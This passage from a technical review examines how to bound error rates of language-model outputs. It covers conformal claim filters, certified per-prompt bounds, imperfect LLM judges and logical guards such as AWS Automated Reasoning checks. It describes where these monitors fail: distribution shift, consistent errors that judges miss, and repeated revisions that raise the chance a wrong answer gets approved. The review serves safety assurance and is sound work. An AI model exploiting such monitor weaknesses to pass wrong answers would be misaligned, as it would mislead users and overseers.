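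The textbook also gives a stricter version with a stated confidence. With 99 calibration answers, the filter would use the 95th smallest threshold instead of the 90th, and the developer could be at least 95% confident that the true error rate is no more than 10%. Four of the calibration answers would still contain a false claim after filtering, and the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for four failures in 99 is below 10%. This version requires independent examples from a single distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. A hospital that calibrates its filter once and then uses it on thousands of summaries needs the stricter version, because that one calibration determines the error rate for all of them.

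### What the average leaves out

The guarantee also averages over questions. Suppose that 80% of a hospital's summaries concern routine admissions and 20% concern transplant patients. If the filter leaves 97% of the routine summaries free of false claims but only 62% of the transplant summaries, it meets a 90% target overall. A transplant surgeon who relied on that figure would expect false claims in 10% of summaries but would see them in 38%.

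Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found this kind of variation in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. They had GPT-3.5 write biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, and compared the filter's error rates for people whose pages had many or few visitors. The error rate was higher for less popular people, about whom the model had probably seen little text in training.

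A filter can also meet its target by deleting almost everything, since an empty answer contains no false claims. In an extreme case, a filter that returned nothing for 90% of questions and left the other answers untouched would meet a 10% error target even if all of those other answers were wrong. Cherian and colleagues give a more realistic example. When someone asks GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine, the standard filter has to delete nearly the whole answer to meet a 10% error target.

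In a clinical summary, every true claim that the filter deletes becomes an omission, and the conformal guarantee puts no limit on those.

The last step, joining the surviving claims into readable text, can introduce new errors. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof assumes that this step neither adds nor removes claims, but they used GPT-4 for it. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) objects that a model that repairs the filtered text can fabricate again. It instead calibrates how the model generates answers, so that the model produces a complete answer of sufficient quality rather than one with claims removed. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest a simpler precaution, which is to show users the list of surviving claims beside the finished text.

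### Guarantees for groups of questions

Cherian and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is a threshold that depends on the question, so that the guarantee holds separately within groups chosen in advance, such as medical specialties. On the biographies, this kept the error rate close to the target for both popular and obscure people by keeping more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones. But the researchers had to allow up to three false claims per biography, because the scores were so unreliable that a stricter limit would have left little text.

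The groups can't shrink to a single patient because, without strong assumptions about the data, a method that guaranteed the target for every possible question would have to delete almost everything. Each group also needs its own labelled answers. For ten separate groups of patients and a target of one in 1,000, a developer would need at least 999 in each group, or about 10,000 in total.

The second remedy is a better score. Cherian and colleagues trained a weighted combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible. On medical questions with a 10% error target, the average share of claims kept rose from 24% to 39%.

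The third is to let the guarantee vary. For each question, the method sets an error target that should keep at least 70% of the claims, and reports the resulting probability that the answer is free of false claims. For the shingles question, this probability is 63%, and almost all of the answer remains. The reported probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and were well calibrated, meaning that answers with a reported probability of around 70% were free of false claims about 70% of the time. A clinician could use them to decide which answers to check first, but they are far too low to serve as a safety bound. Another limitation is that GPT-3.5 labelled the claims by comparing each one with a reference answer, and physicians had written the reference answers for only 201 of the several thousand questions.

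### When conditions change after calibration

All these guarantees depend on new answers resembling the calibration answers. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when they do not. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model relevant documents to answer from, much as a clinical summariser works from a patient's record. The tests always supplied a suitable document, so retrieval mistakes could not affect the results.

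In one test, they filtered answers from small open models using two thresholds, one calibrated on 50 of Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 examples and the other on 50 examples from the model being tested. With the GPT-4 threshold, the share of answers free of false claims often fell below the target, especially for mathematics. Some scoring methods met the target with one model, though they removed many true claims, but missed it with another. A supplier who switches to a newer language model therefore cannot assume that the old threshold still works.

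In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each answer with plausible falsehoods written by a language model. The share of answers free of false claims dropped sharply, even at 10% for mathematics. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose five of an answer's 20 claims are such falsehoods. If each independently has a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%.

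Chen and colleagues then added falsehoods to the calibration answers too. When the test answers contained 25% added falsehoods, calibrating with 10% still missed the target. Calibrating with 25% met it again, but raised the threshold so much that filtering left many answers empty. A developer would also have to know the right percentage in advance.

The labels in this study were uncertain. GPT-5-nano assigned them, and on a sample of 200 claims it agreed with each of two graduate students about 77% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 73% of the time. The study also found that a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a statement often scored claims as well as much larger language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

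Calibration can become invalid when the operator changes how a model runs, even if the model stays the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) examined this in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, using eight small language models and 12 combinations of two settings. The settings were numerical precision, which operators often reduce to save memory, and temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable tokens. If one token is 16 times as probable as another at a temperature of 1, it is four times as probable at 2 and 256 times at 0.5.

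The audit covered multiple-choice and classification tasks, for which conformal prediction returns a short list of options that should include the correct one 90% of the time. A threshold calibrated at a high temperature can fail at a low one, because lowering the temperature can take nearly all the probability away from a correct answer ranked second. The table shows how often the list included the correct option, averaged over the eight models, when they ran at low precision and a temperature of 0.5.

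| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | Calibrated with other settings, average | Calibrated with other settings, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth benchmark, the average loss was only a few points. The differences between models were large and hard to predict. In a related experiment on DBpedia-14, the worst-case figure was 89% for one model and 22% for another. Calibrating separately for each of the 12 combinations and using the most conservative threshold restored the target in nearly every case, but made the lists longer.

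The same problem could affect claim filters, though Doula and Mühlhäuser did not test them. At a lower temperature, the five extra answers used to compute Mohri and Hashimoto's score would resemble one another more. A false claim would then tend to appear in more of them, so it would score higher and be more likely to pass the filter. A contract that fixes the model's version should therefore fix its settings too.

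### Correcting for a known shift

If developers know that the new questions differ from the calibration questions, they can give more weight to the calibration questions that most resemble the new ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by converting each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then training a classifier to tell calibration questions from new ones. Calibration questions that the classifier misclassifies as new get a high weight.

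The study tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With standard calibration, every model's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models missed the target on more than half. Reweighting raised median coverage for every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, while making the lists of options only modestly longer.

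The correction reduces the effective sample size. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 calibration questions get a weight of 10 and the other 950 get a weight of 0.1. The sample is then equivalent to about 71 equally weighted questions, by a standard formula that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. The smallest error target the method can support rises from about 0.1% to 1.7%.

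The theoretical guarantee also becomes weaker:

P(the list includes the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α − gap

The gap depends on how much the distribution of scores differs between old and new questions, and measuring that difference requires labelled answers to the new ones. A developer with enough of those answers could use them to recalibrate instead.

### Systems that abstain

A system can also withhold the whole answer when its confidence is low. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) measures the share of questions such a system declines and the share of its responses that are hallucinations it failed to withhold. Conformal calibration can cap the share of hallucinations while the developer tries to keep the share of declined questions low.

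Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) apply the idea to computer security in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*. After a cyberattack, a language model proposes several next steps for recovering the network and predicts how much longer recovery would take after each one. If the predictions disagree too much, the system abstains. It then tests its preferred action on a digital replica of the network or asks an expert, gives the result to the model, and has it propose new actions. Hammar and colleagues count an action as hallucinated, for example patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist, if it does not shorten the expected time to recovery. In tests on four public datasets, their system recovered up to 30% faster than models such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

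The abstention threshold is set using only calibration cases in which the preferred action was a hallucination. The same ranking argument as before proves that the system acts on at most a chosen share κ of such cases. This bound on the system's false acceptance rate also holds on average over calibration samples.

That is useful, but it does not bound the share of accepted actions that are wrong. Suppose the preferred action is wrong 20% of the time and κ is 5%. Wrong actions that get through then make up 1% of all cases. If the system accepts half of the correct actions, those make up 40% of all cases, and one accepted action in 41 is wrong. If it accepts only 5% of the correct actions, those make up 4%, and one in five is wrong. A safety case would therefore have to state how often the model is wrong and how often the system accepts correct actions. The guarantee also covers only one round.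 If the system abstains and tries again, the new proposals take the feedback into account and may no longer resemble the calibration cases.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested abstention under changed conditions for language models that choose from a fixed list of options. They aimed for at most 10% of the answers given to be wrong, and set the threshold for abstaining with a Clopper-Pearson limit at 90% confidence. A score that combined several warning signs missed the target in three to five of 27 tests. A score based only on the model's highest probability, certified the same way, missed it in five to 15. A conformal method that answered only when a single option remained on its list missed it in nine to 14, although its guarantee covers the lists and not the error rate among the answers given. At 90% confidence, up to about three failures in 27 would be unsurprising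 even without a shift, so the first result is fairly good. But Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for a shift the system has not seen.

### What a safety case could use

A conformal filter could support a claim such as "after filtering, at most one summary in 20 contains an unsupported statement, with 95% confidence". Under the stricter version of the method, 59 labelled summaries are enough for this claim if the filter uses the highest of their thresholds. The target error rates in the experiments above were mostly between 5% and 20%, which is 50 to 200 times the one in 1,000 that Bloomfield and Rushby call weak assurance. A filter with such a target would therefore need other safeguards behind it.

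The safety case would have to defend the assumption of exchangeability, or of independence for the stricter version. The case's developers would need evidence that the calibration questions match the operational profile, and that calibration used the same model, settings, claim splitter and scoring method as the deployed system. They would also need a separate allowance for labelling errors. Any remaining doubt about exchangeability raises the bound. Under the conservative rule of Bishop and colleagues, having only 95% confidence in the assumption raises a 10% limit on the chance of a faulty answer to 14.5%.

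Ordinary testing shares much of this burden, but unlike the conformal guarantee, it also covers errors introduced when a model rewrites the surviving claims. Once the developers have fixed the threshold, they can test the finished system on fresh answers. It therefore makes sense to use conformal calibration to set the filter and a fresh test to justify the bound. The developers could repeat both regularly on random samples of real summaries to notice any shift soon after it happens.

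## Certified bounds from sampling a single prompt

The conformal guarantee averages over questions, so it doesn't describe how often a model fails on a particular question. Other researchers fix a single prompt and bound how often the model fails when an operator runs it repeatedly. This failure rate is f(x) in the formula from the reactor example. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds it, counting an output as a failure if an automatic judge classes it as unacceptable.

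### The tree of possible answers

A model's possible answers to one prompt form a tree. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of a complete answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. In principle, a program could follow every path, have the judge assess every answer, and add up the probabilities of the bad ones. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 128 tokens, there are 10<sup>640</sup> paths, so the program has to stop with most of the tree unexplored.

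Exploring only some of the possible outputs can still bound the chance of a fabrication. Suppose a patient's record lists only a penicillin allergy, and the summary begins "The patient is allergic to". The model gives "penicillin" a probability of 0.90, "latex" 0.06, "aspirin" 0.03 and all other tokens 0.01. The latex and aspirin branches are false whatever follows, so the chance of a fabrication is at least 0.09. After "penicillin", the model ends the answer with probability 0.95, so the probability of this correct answer is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. The chance of a fabrication is therefore at most 0.145. The gap between 0.09 and 0.145 is the total probability of the unexplored paths, and further exploration can only narrow it.

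These limits need no confidence level, because the program reads the probabilities from the model instead of estimating them from samples. The lower limit can prove that a model fails too often, but only the upper limit can support a claim that failures are rare.

Nazeri and colleagues use the tree only for the lower limit. Their program searches first where the network's internal activity resembles its activity during known bad answers. If this resemblance is a poor guide, the lower limit will be too low to be useful but still valid, because the program adds up only the probabilities of answers the judge has classed as bad. For the upper limit, they sample complete answers and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval. The table shows their results for four prompts, with 1,000 generated tokens for each method and the same sampling settings throughout.

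| Model and prompt | Lower limit from the tree | Lower limit from samples | Upper limit from samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, prompt 1 | 2 × 10<sup>-14</sup> | 0 | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompt 2 | 4 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 0 | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompt 3 | 8 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | 0 | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompt 4 | 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 0 | 10.2% |

The tree search proved that both models can fail on these prompts, which sampling had not shown. But for prompt 2, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about one in 2.4 million to one in 19. The upper limits are high mainly because the samples were small. An upper limit of 26%, for example, corresponds to about 12 clean answers. By the zero-failure rule, more clean answers would lower these limits.

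*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gets both limits from the tree by always exploring the most probable unfinished answer first. It tested five open models on 300 prompts per task, most of them designed to provoke bad behaviour. On a toxicity task, the average failure probability for Qwen3-4B was between 9% and 32%. The program certified 142 prompts as safe, meaning a failure probability of at most 10%, and 54 as risky, but could not classify the other 104. A limit of one in 1,000 would require resolving at least 99.9% of the probability. Answers in this task were at most 32 tokens long, and the number of paths grows quickly with length, so a clinical summary of several hundred tokens is probably out of reach for now. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which a customer who uses the model over the internet may not have.

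### From one prompt to many

A product's safety case needs the average of f(x) over the operational profile, and a collection of single-prompt bounds may say little about that average. Suppose a supplier picks 1,000 patient records and proves that its summariser fabricates in at most one run in 10,000 on each. But 2% of real records come from a kind of patient missing from the collection, and on those the model fabricates in half its runs. The real rate is then

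0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0101

or about one in 100, a hundred times the proven figure. Another thousand records of the familiar kinds would not reveal the problem.

If the records are drawn at random, single-prompt bounds can support a limit on the overall fabrication rate, but they add almost nothing to what random sampling already provides. Suppose 2,995 randomly drawn records each have a proven rate of at most 1 in 10,000. By the zero-failure rule, the supplier can be 95% confident that at most 1 record in 1,000 has a higher rate. The model might fabricate every time on such records, so the overall limit is 0.001 + 0.0001, or 1.1 in 1,000. If the supplier had run the model once on each of the 2,995 records and found no fabrication, the limit would have been 1 in 1,000.

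The simpler test also takes far less computation. Showing a rate of at most one in 10,000 by sampling takes 29,956 clean runs per record at 95% confidence, or about 90 million runs for the whole set. Even then, around 150 of the 2,995 bounds could be false, since each has up to a 5% chance of error.

Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random and report the share that their program certifies as risky. In a privacy task, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts gave each model more than a 10% chance of leaking an email address. This is strong evidence of a problem when the models are attacked, but it does not measure the risk in ordinary use.

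### Asking several times

Single-prompt rates are more useful when a system can run a prompt several times before it answers. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, study tasks with a fixed input and one clear answer, such as finding a word in a text. If each run is correct with probability c, the chance that N independent runs are all wrong is

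(1 − c)<sup>N</sup>

In one test, Qwen3-4B correctly found the sixth word of a sentence 46% of the time. At that rate, ten runs would all be wrong only about 0.2% of the time.

The user needs one answer, however, and a random pick from the ten is still right only 46% of the time. Rautenberg and Schippkus therefore have a judge, which can be another language model, accept or reject each answer. Let u be the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer and w the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

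(1 − c)w / [(1 − c)w + cu]

If the judge accepts 75% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, 28% of the accepted answers are wrong. This share does not depend on the number of runs, N, because extra runs produce more wrong candidates as well as more correct ones. To lower it, the system has to improve the judging. If the system asks the judge about each accepted answer 17 more times and keeps only answers that win a majority of votes, the share falls to about 0.5%, and it continues to fall exponentially with the number of votes.

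These predictions matched the results of 10,000 trials. But the judge in the trials was a short program that took the correct verdict and reversed it at random a quarter of the time. Its votes were independent by design, so the trials confirm the algebra but don't show that a real judge's votes would be independent.

### When the model repeats its mistake

Separate runs of one prompt can be independent if each starts afresh and the program samples at random. But c, the chance of a correct answer, varies between prompts and can be zero. Consider two models that are each right 90% of the time. One has a 90% chance of being right on every prompt, so five runs are all wrong on about one prompt in 100,000. The other is always right on 90% of prompts and always wrong on the rest, so all its runs are wrong on 10% of prompts, whether there are five runs or five hundred.

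Real models resemble both. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all of 15 random samples as well as in its most probable answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of these consistent ones stayed level or even rose slightly. (Fifteen identical answers do not prove that c is zero. At 95% confidence, it could still be as high as 18%.)

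Tan and colleagues also tested a method that treats disagreement between samples as a sign of error. They measured how often it rated a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, a test on which guessing scores 50%. The method scored 82% to 92% on inconsistent errors but only 36% to 54% on consistent ones. Conformal filters that score claims by how often they recur in repeated answers have the same weakness.

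Using a second model may help detect consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made consistent ones, and adding signals from a second model improved detection in nearly every test. The same applies to judges. If a judge accepts 25% of wrong answers because it always misses the same ones, taking 17 votes from that judge will not catch any of them.

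### Checking a prompt before answering it

Chance-constrained inference, the method that Mohandas proposes, does not assume that the model is usually right on a prompt. It tests each prompt first. The operator sets a risk budget ε, the highest acceptable rate of bad answers. The system then samples answers one at a time, and after n of them calculates a margin around the share that the judge has called bad:

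√[ln(2 log<sub>2</sub>(2n) / δ) / (2n)]

Here δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. If the share plus the margin is at most ε, the system declares the prompt feasible and returns a fresh answer. If the share minus the margin is above ε, it declares the prompt infeasible and declines to answer. Otherwise it samples again, up to a maximum, and declines if it still can't decide. The margin is wider than an ordinary interval's because it has to hold at every n simultaneously. With an ordinary margin, a system that checked after every sample could stop when the share happened to be low by chance.

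The infeasible verdict is an advantage over repetition. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time will exhaust its budget quickly, provided the judge recognises the answer as wrong. In tests of Llama 3.3 70B with a budget of 40%, the system accepted every easy question and half of the medium ones, and rejected all the hard ones, such as questions about future events.

However, those results don't fit the published formula. With a 40% budget, the formula requires at least 17 clean answers to accept a prompt and at least seven bad ones to reject it. Mohandas reports averages of 9.3 samples for the easy questions and 6.1 for the hard ones. The experiments therefore cannot have followed the formula exactly, and it is unclear whether the 95% confidence applies to them.

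The formula also needs many samples when the budget is small. Accepting a prompt with a 1% budget would take about 32,000 clean answers, compared with 299 in a test of fixed size. A budget of one in 1,000 would take about 3.4 million. The margin assumes results vary as much as a coin toss, even when failures are rare, so a budget ten times smaller needs roughly a hundred times as many samples.

### What an imperfect judge reports

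All these methods count failures by the judge's verdicts. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches, and a the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. The judge flags real failures at a rate of ps and good outputs at a rate of (1 − p)a, so the observed rate is

o = ps + (1 − p)a

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for the share of correct answers, and points out that the raw figure is unbiased only for a perfect judge. With a judge that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of output, a true failure rate of 1% appears as

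0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059

or 5.9%. Only about one flag in six is a real failure. A model that never failed would still appear to fail 5% of the time, so under chance-constrained inference it could almost never pass a 1% budget.

Solving for p gives a correction that statisticians have used for medical screening tests since 1978:

p = (o − a) / (s − a)

For the example, (0.059 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.01, as it should be. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this to language models. Since nobody knows s and a exactly, people have to label some outputs so that the developers can estimate them, and those estimates add uncertainty. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

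[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)<sup>2</sup> a(1 − a)/m<sub>good</sub> + p<sup>2</sup> s(1 − s)/m<sub>bad</sub>] / (s − a)<sup>2</sup>

where the judge labels n outputs, and people label m<sub>good</sub> good ones and m<sub>bad</sub> bad ones. Suppose people label 1,000 random outputs and find ten failures, and the judge labels another 100,000. The corrected estimate is 1%, plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. The people's labels alone would have given an interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The 100,000 extra verdicts have made the estimate worse, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the middle term, the judge's false alarms.

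Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge is better than using the same human labels directly. As a rule of thumb, the judge has to be wrong less often than the model it is judging. A judge that is right 95% of the time is better only if the true failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. At a failure rate of 1%, the judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time, and at 0.1%, more than 99.9%.

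The difficulty is greater still for a safety case, which has to show that the rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit into a threshold for the observed rate, then lower the threshold to allow for uncertainty about the judge. With the 95% judge, a limit of one in 1,000 converts to an observed rate of 5.09%, while a perfect model has an observed rate of 5%. For even a 50% chance of certifying the perfect model at 95% confidence, the developers would need about 160,000 good outputs with human labels. Without the judge, they would need 2,995.

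Feng and colleagues found that a good judge does help at much looser limits, such as a failure rate of 25%. They acknowledge that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures. Prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge's average by its average error on the human-labelled outputs, often had a better chance of certifying a good model. But Lee and colleagues show that this method becomes biased if the failure rate in the labelled outputs differs from the rate in the test. The older correction avoids this bias as long as s and a stay the same.

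### How accurate model judges are

Recent LLM judges fall well short of 99.9% accuracy. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unsupported content in summaries of news articles. The models matched the original human labels 86% to 89% of the time. Two of the researchers then reviewed 141 disputed cases. Where both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases in one dataset and 87% in the other. With the revised labels, accuracy rose to between 90% and 96%. These figures may overstate the models' accuracy, because the reviewers saw the models' reasons before deciding and did not re-examine cases where the models agreed with the original label.

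The judge's instructions also affect its errors. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, with human labels for 900 answers to general questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two people scored 0.81 and every automatic method scored substantially lower. Many judges erred mostly in one direction. When told to check an answer against a short reference, they flagged true details that the reference did not mention. Telling them to look for factual errors instead reduced this bias for most judges. For a clinical summary, though, support in the record is usually the right test, so the developers would have to choose instructions that match their definition of failure.

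Better judges also cost more. Of the models compared in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with human labels, but it was too expensive to use on the full experiment. The researchers checked the judges on 108 outputs not used for tuning. Even if a judge had agreed with the human labels on all 108, its error rate could still be as high as 2.7% at 95% confidence.

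### Letting people check the flags

A judge can still save human effort if people review everything it flags. Their review removes the false alarms, so the developers only need to estimate how many failures the judge misses, which they can do by planting some. Suppose a judge catches 180 of 200 planted fabrications and wrongly flags 10% of good summaries. The developers can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of such fabrications. They then run it on about 3,500 random summaries, and people check the 350 or so that it flags. If none contains a real fabrication, the developers can be at least 90% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. The confidence is lower because this result combines two 95% limits. People read about a tenth as many summaries as they would have without the judge.

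This calculation depends on reviewers checking the flags correctly, in addition to the usual doubt about whether planted errors resemble real ones. Valjakka and colleagues report an agreement score for two people that implies the two labeled roughly one answer in ten differently. Until reviewers share a definition of fabrication precise enough to settle most of those cases, a limit of one in 1,000 will depend on which reviewer checks the flags.

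## Logical checkers that filter a model's output

The checks that testers use to count a model's failures can also run on every answer in service and block the ones that fail. A component that does this is called a guard. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) want to trust the model as little as possible and use guards that engineers can assure by conventional means. They describe this as "safe use of AI", as opposed to trying to make "safe AI".

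### Putting a guard after the model

One of their examples is an AI-flown drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can then take over. The safety case has to show that these two systems work, which is a familiar problem, and it needs hardly any evidence about the AI.

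Unlike a language model, a guard this simple has a real chance of being free of faults. Suppose a model errs on 5% of demands, and experts are 99% confident that its guard has no faults. Even if a faulty guard would let every error through, the chance that an error gets past the guard on the next demand is at most 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. This assumes that the experts' doubt about the guard is unrelated to the model's error rate.

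Developers can also put safeguards inside the model, through training or instructions. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) wrote accounting rules in formal logic and inserted them into a model's prompt. The rules raised the model's factual correctness on financial questions by 4.3 percentage points, to 94.7%, but nothing blocked answers that broke them. Bloomfield and Rushby object that built-in guardrails rely on the model's own interpretation of the situation, so a single misinterpretation can cause both the model and its guardrails to fail.

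Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* that an outside check makes most sense when the rules are exact, violations have serious consequences, and checking a solution takes much less computation than finding one. In their Sudoku tests, one neural network solved 98.3% of puzzles like those it had trained on, but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer digits filled in. A short program can recognise every wrong grid in either group, so its false acceptance rate stays at zero when the puzzles change.

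Few guards for text are that good. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and its guard accepts 1% of wrong answers and 60% of correct ones. On average, the system delivers 0.5 wrong answers and 570 correct ones, so about 0.09% of delivered answers are wrong, compared with 5% of the drafts. It also withholds 380 correct answers, so someone has to handle those questions another way.

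### How Automated Reasoning checks work

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product called Automated Reasoning checks, which screens a model's answers about written rules, such as an airline's refund policy or a bank's mortgage conditions. AWS announced its general release in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). Bayless, Buliani and colleagues explain how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025).

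The customer first uploads a policy document. A language model translates it, passage by passage, into variables and logical rules, which the customer's experts can inspect, test and correct. When a chatbot later drafts an answer, language models translate the question and answer into premises, P, and a conclusion, C. They do this three times, and by default the check continues only if all three translations agree in meaning. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once, then tests the conclusion against the rules, M:

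- If M, P and "not C" cannot all hold, the conclusion follows from the rules and the answer is valid.
- If M, P and C cannot all hold, the answer is invalid.
- If C could be either true or false, the rules do not settle the matter, and the solver gives an example of each case.

In one example, a park charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. Visitors can pay part of the price with credit, which costs 60 cents per dollar, but using credit caps the discount at 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot answers no. The obvious calculation supports this answer, since $37.50 less 40% is $22.50, the fee raises it to $32.50, and tax brings the total to $35.75.

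The solver found a cheaper way. With the 25% discount and the fee, the price is about $38.13. The visitor buys $15 of credit for $9 and pays the other $23.13 in cash, for a total of $32.13, or $35.34 with tax. The chatbot's answer does not follow from the rules, so the guard withholds it. Two Claude models judged the same answer without a solver, and both approved it.

### What "up to 99% verification accuracy" measures

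AWS does not define the figure in its announcement. It probably corresponds to what Bayless and colleagues call soundness, which they put at over 99%. In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues define soundness as

1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)

The denominator includes correct answers, so a guard that rejected everything would score 100%.

To measure it, they started from ConditionalQA, a set of questions about documents with answers that hold only under stated conditions. They created wrong answers by removing a condition, reversing a claim or combining contradictory conditions, and added some questions that cannot be answered from the documents. This gave 377 answers that the guard should approve and 186 that it should not. They ran the guard three times on each answer, which gave 1,689 decisions.

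The guard wrongly approved an answer in 10 of 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. But only 558 of the decisions involved wrong answers, so the false acceptance rate was 1.8%. Of the 179 answers the guard approved, 5.6% were wrong. It also rejected 85% of the correct answers. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42%.

An and colleagues chose soundness because their customers want to know how likely a request is to receive a wrong approval. That likelihood depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, and in the test, a third of the decisions concerned wrong answers. The table applies the measured rates to a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time.

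| Guard | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | Wrong share of delivered answers, if 5% of drafts are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINC, another system that translates text into logic | 0.2% | 6.6% | 0.1% |
| AWS, three translations agree | 1.8% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| AWS, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% | 0.9% |
| Three model judges, unanimous | 5.4% | 32.4% | 0.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 21.1% | 86.3% | 1.3% |

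With a single translation, the logical guard did no better than three model judges on the last measure. LINC's lead is based on a single wrong approval, and LINC failed to produce a verdict in 41% of cases. AWS's full system would reduce the error rate from 5% to about 0.6% but would withhold 86% of all answers.

The 1.8% is also uncertain. Its upper 95% confidence limit would be about 3% if the 558 decisions were independent, but they cover only 186 different answers, so the limit should be higher. An and colleagues acknowledge that mechanically altered answers may not resemble real models' mistakes.

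Nobody had corrected the rules in this test by hand. In a separate case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of correcting the rules by hand raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44, and cut the number of wrong answers approved from two to none out of 18. Because there were only 18 wrong answers, the upper limit on the false acceptance rate is still 15%. The people correcting the rules had also held out only about a third of the tests for the final evaluation.

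A chatbot can use the solver's feedback to revise a rejected answer. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers approved from 9% to 46%. But each retry is another chance for a wrong approval. If a model submitted ten wrong versions, and each independently had a 1.8% chance of approval, at least one would get through about 17% of the time. An error bound for such a system has to come from testing the whole loop of checking and revision.

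### Errors in the translation and the policy

The solver is the most reliable part of this guard, but it works only on formulas. A wrong answer can still pass if a language model mistranslates the answer or the policy, or if the policy itself is wrong.

Ryanair's policy first denies refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions, such as passengers denied boarding. The automatic translation turned both passages into absolute rules that contradict each other, so the system could flag the problem. But a rule with the wrong number of days might contradict nothing and go unnoticed. The policy is also unclear about whether passengers who took a flight that left five hours late can claim a refund, and the airline has to decide this because no translation can settle it.

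Translating a requirement repeatedly can expose ambiguity in it. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a language model repeatedly translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. For 12 of them, the translations were not all logically equivalent. One requirement gave a temperature range for the dialysis fluid, and its translations differed on whether exactly 33°C and exactly 40°C were allowed. After the system rewrote the 12 requirements more precisely, the translations agreed.

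In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett instead translate a formula into ordinary language and back into logic, then use a solver to compare the new formula with the original. Both methods detect unstable translations, but a model that misreads a sentence the same way every time can pass either test.

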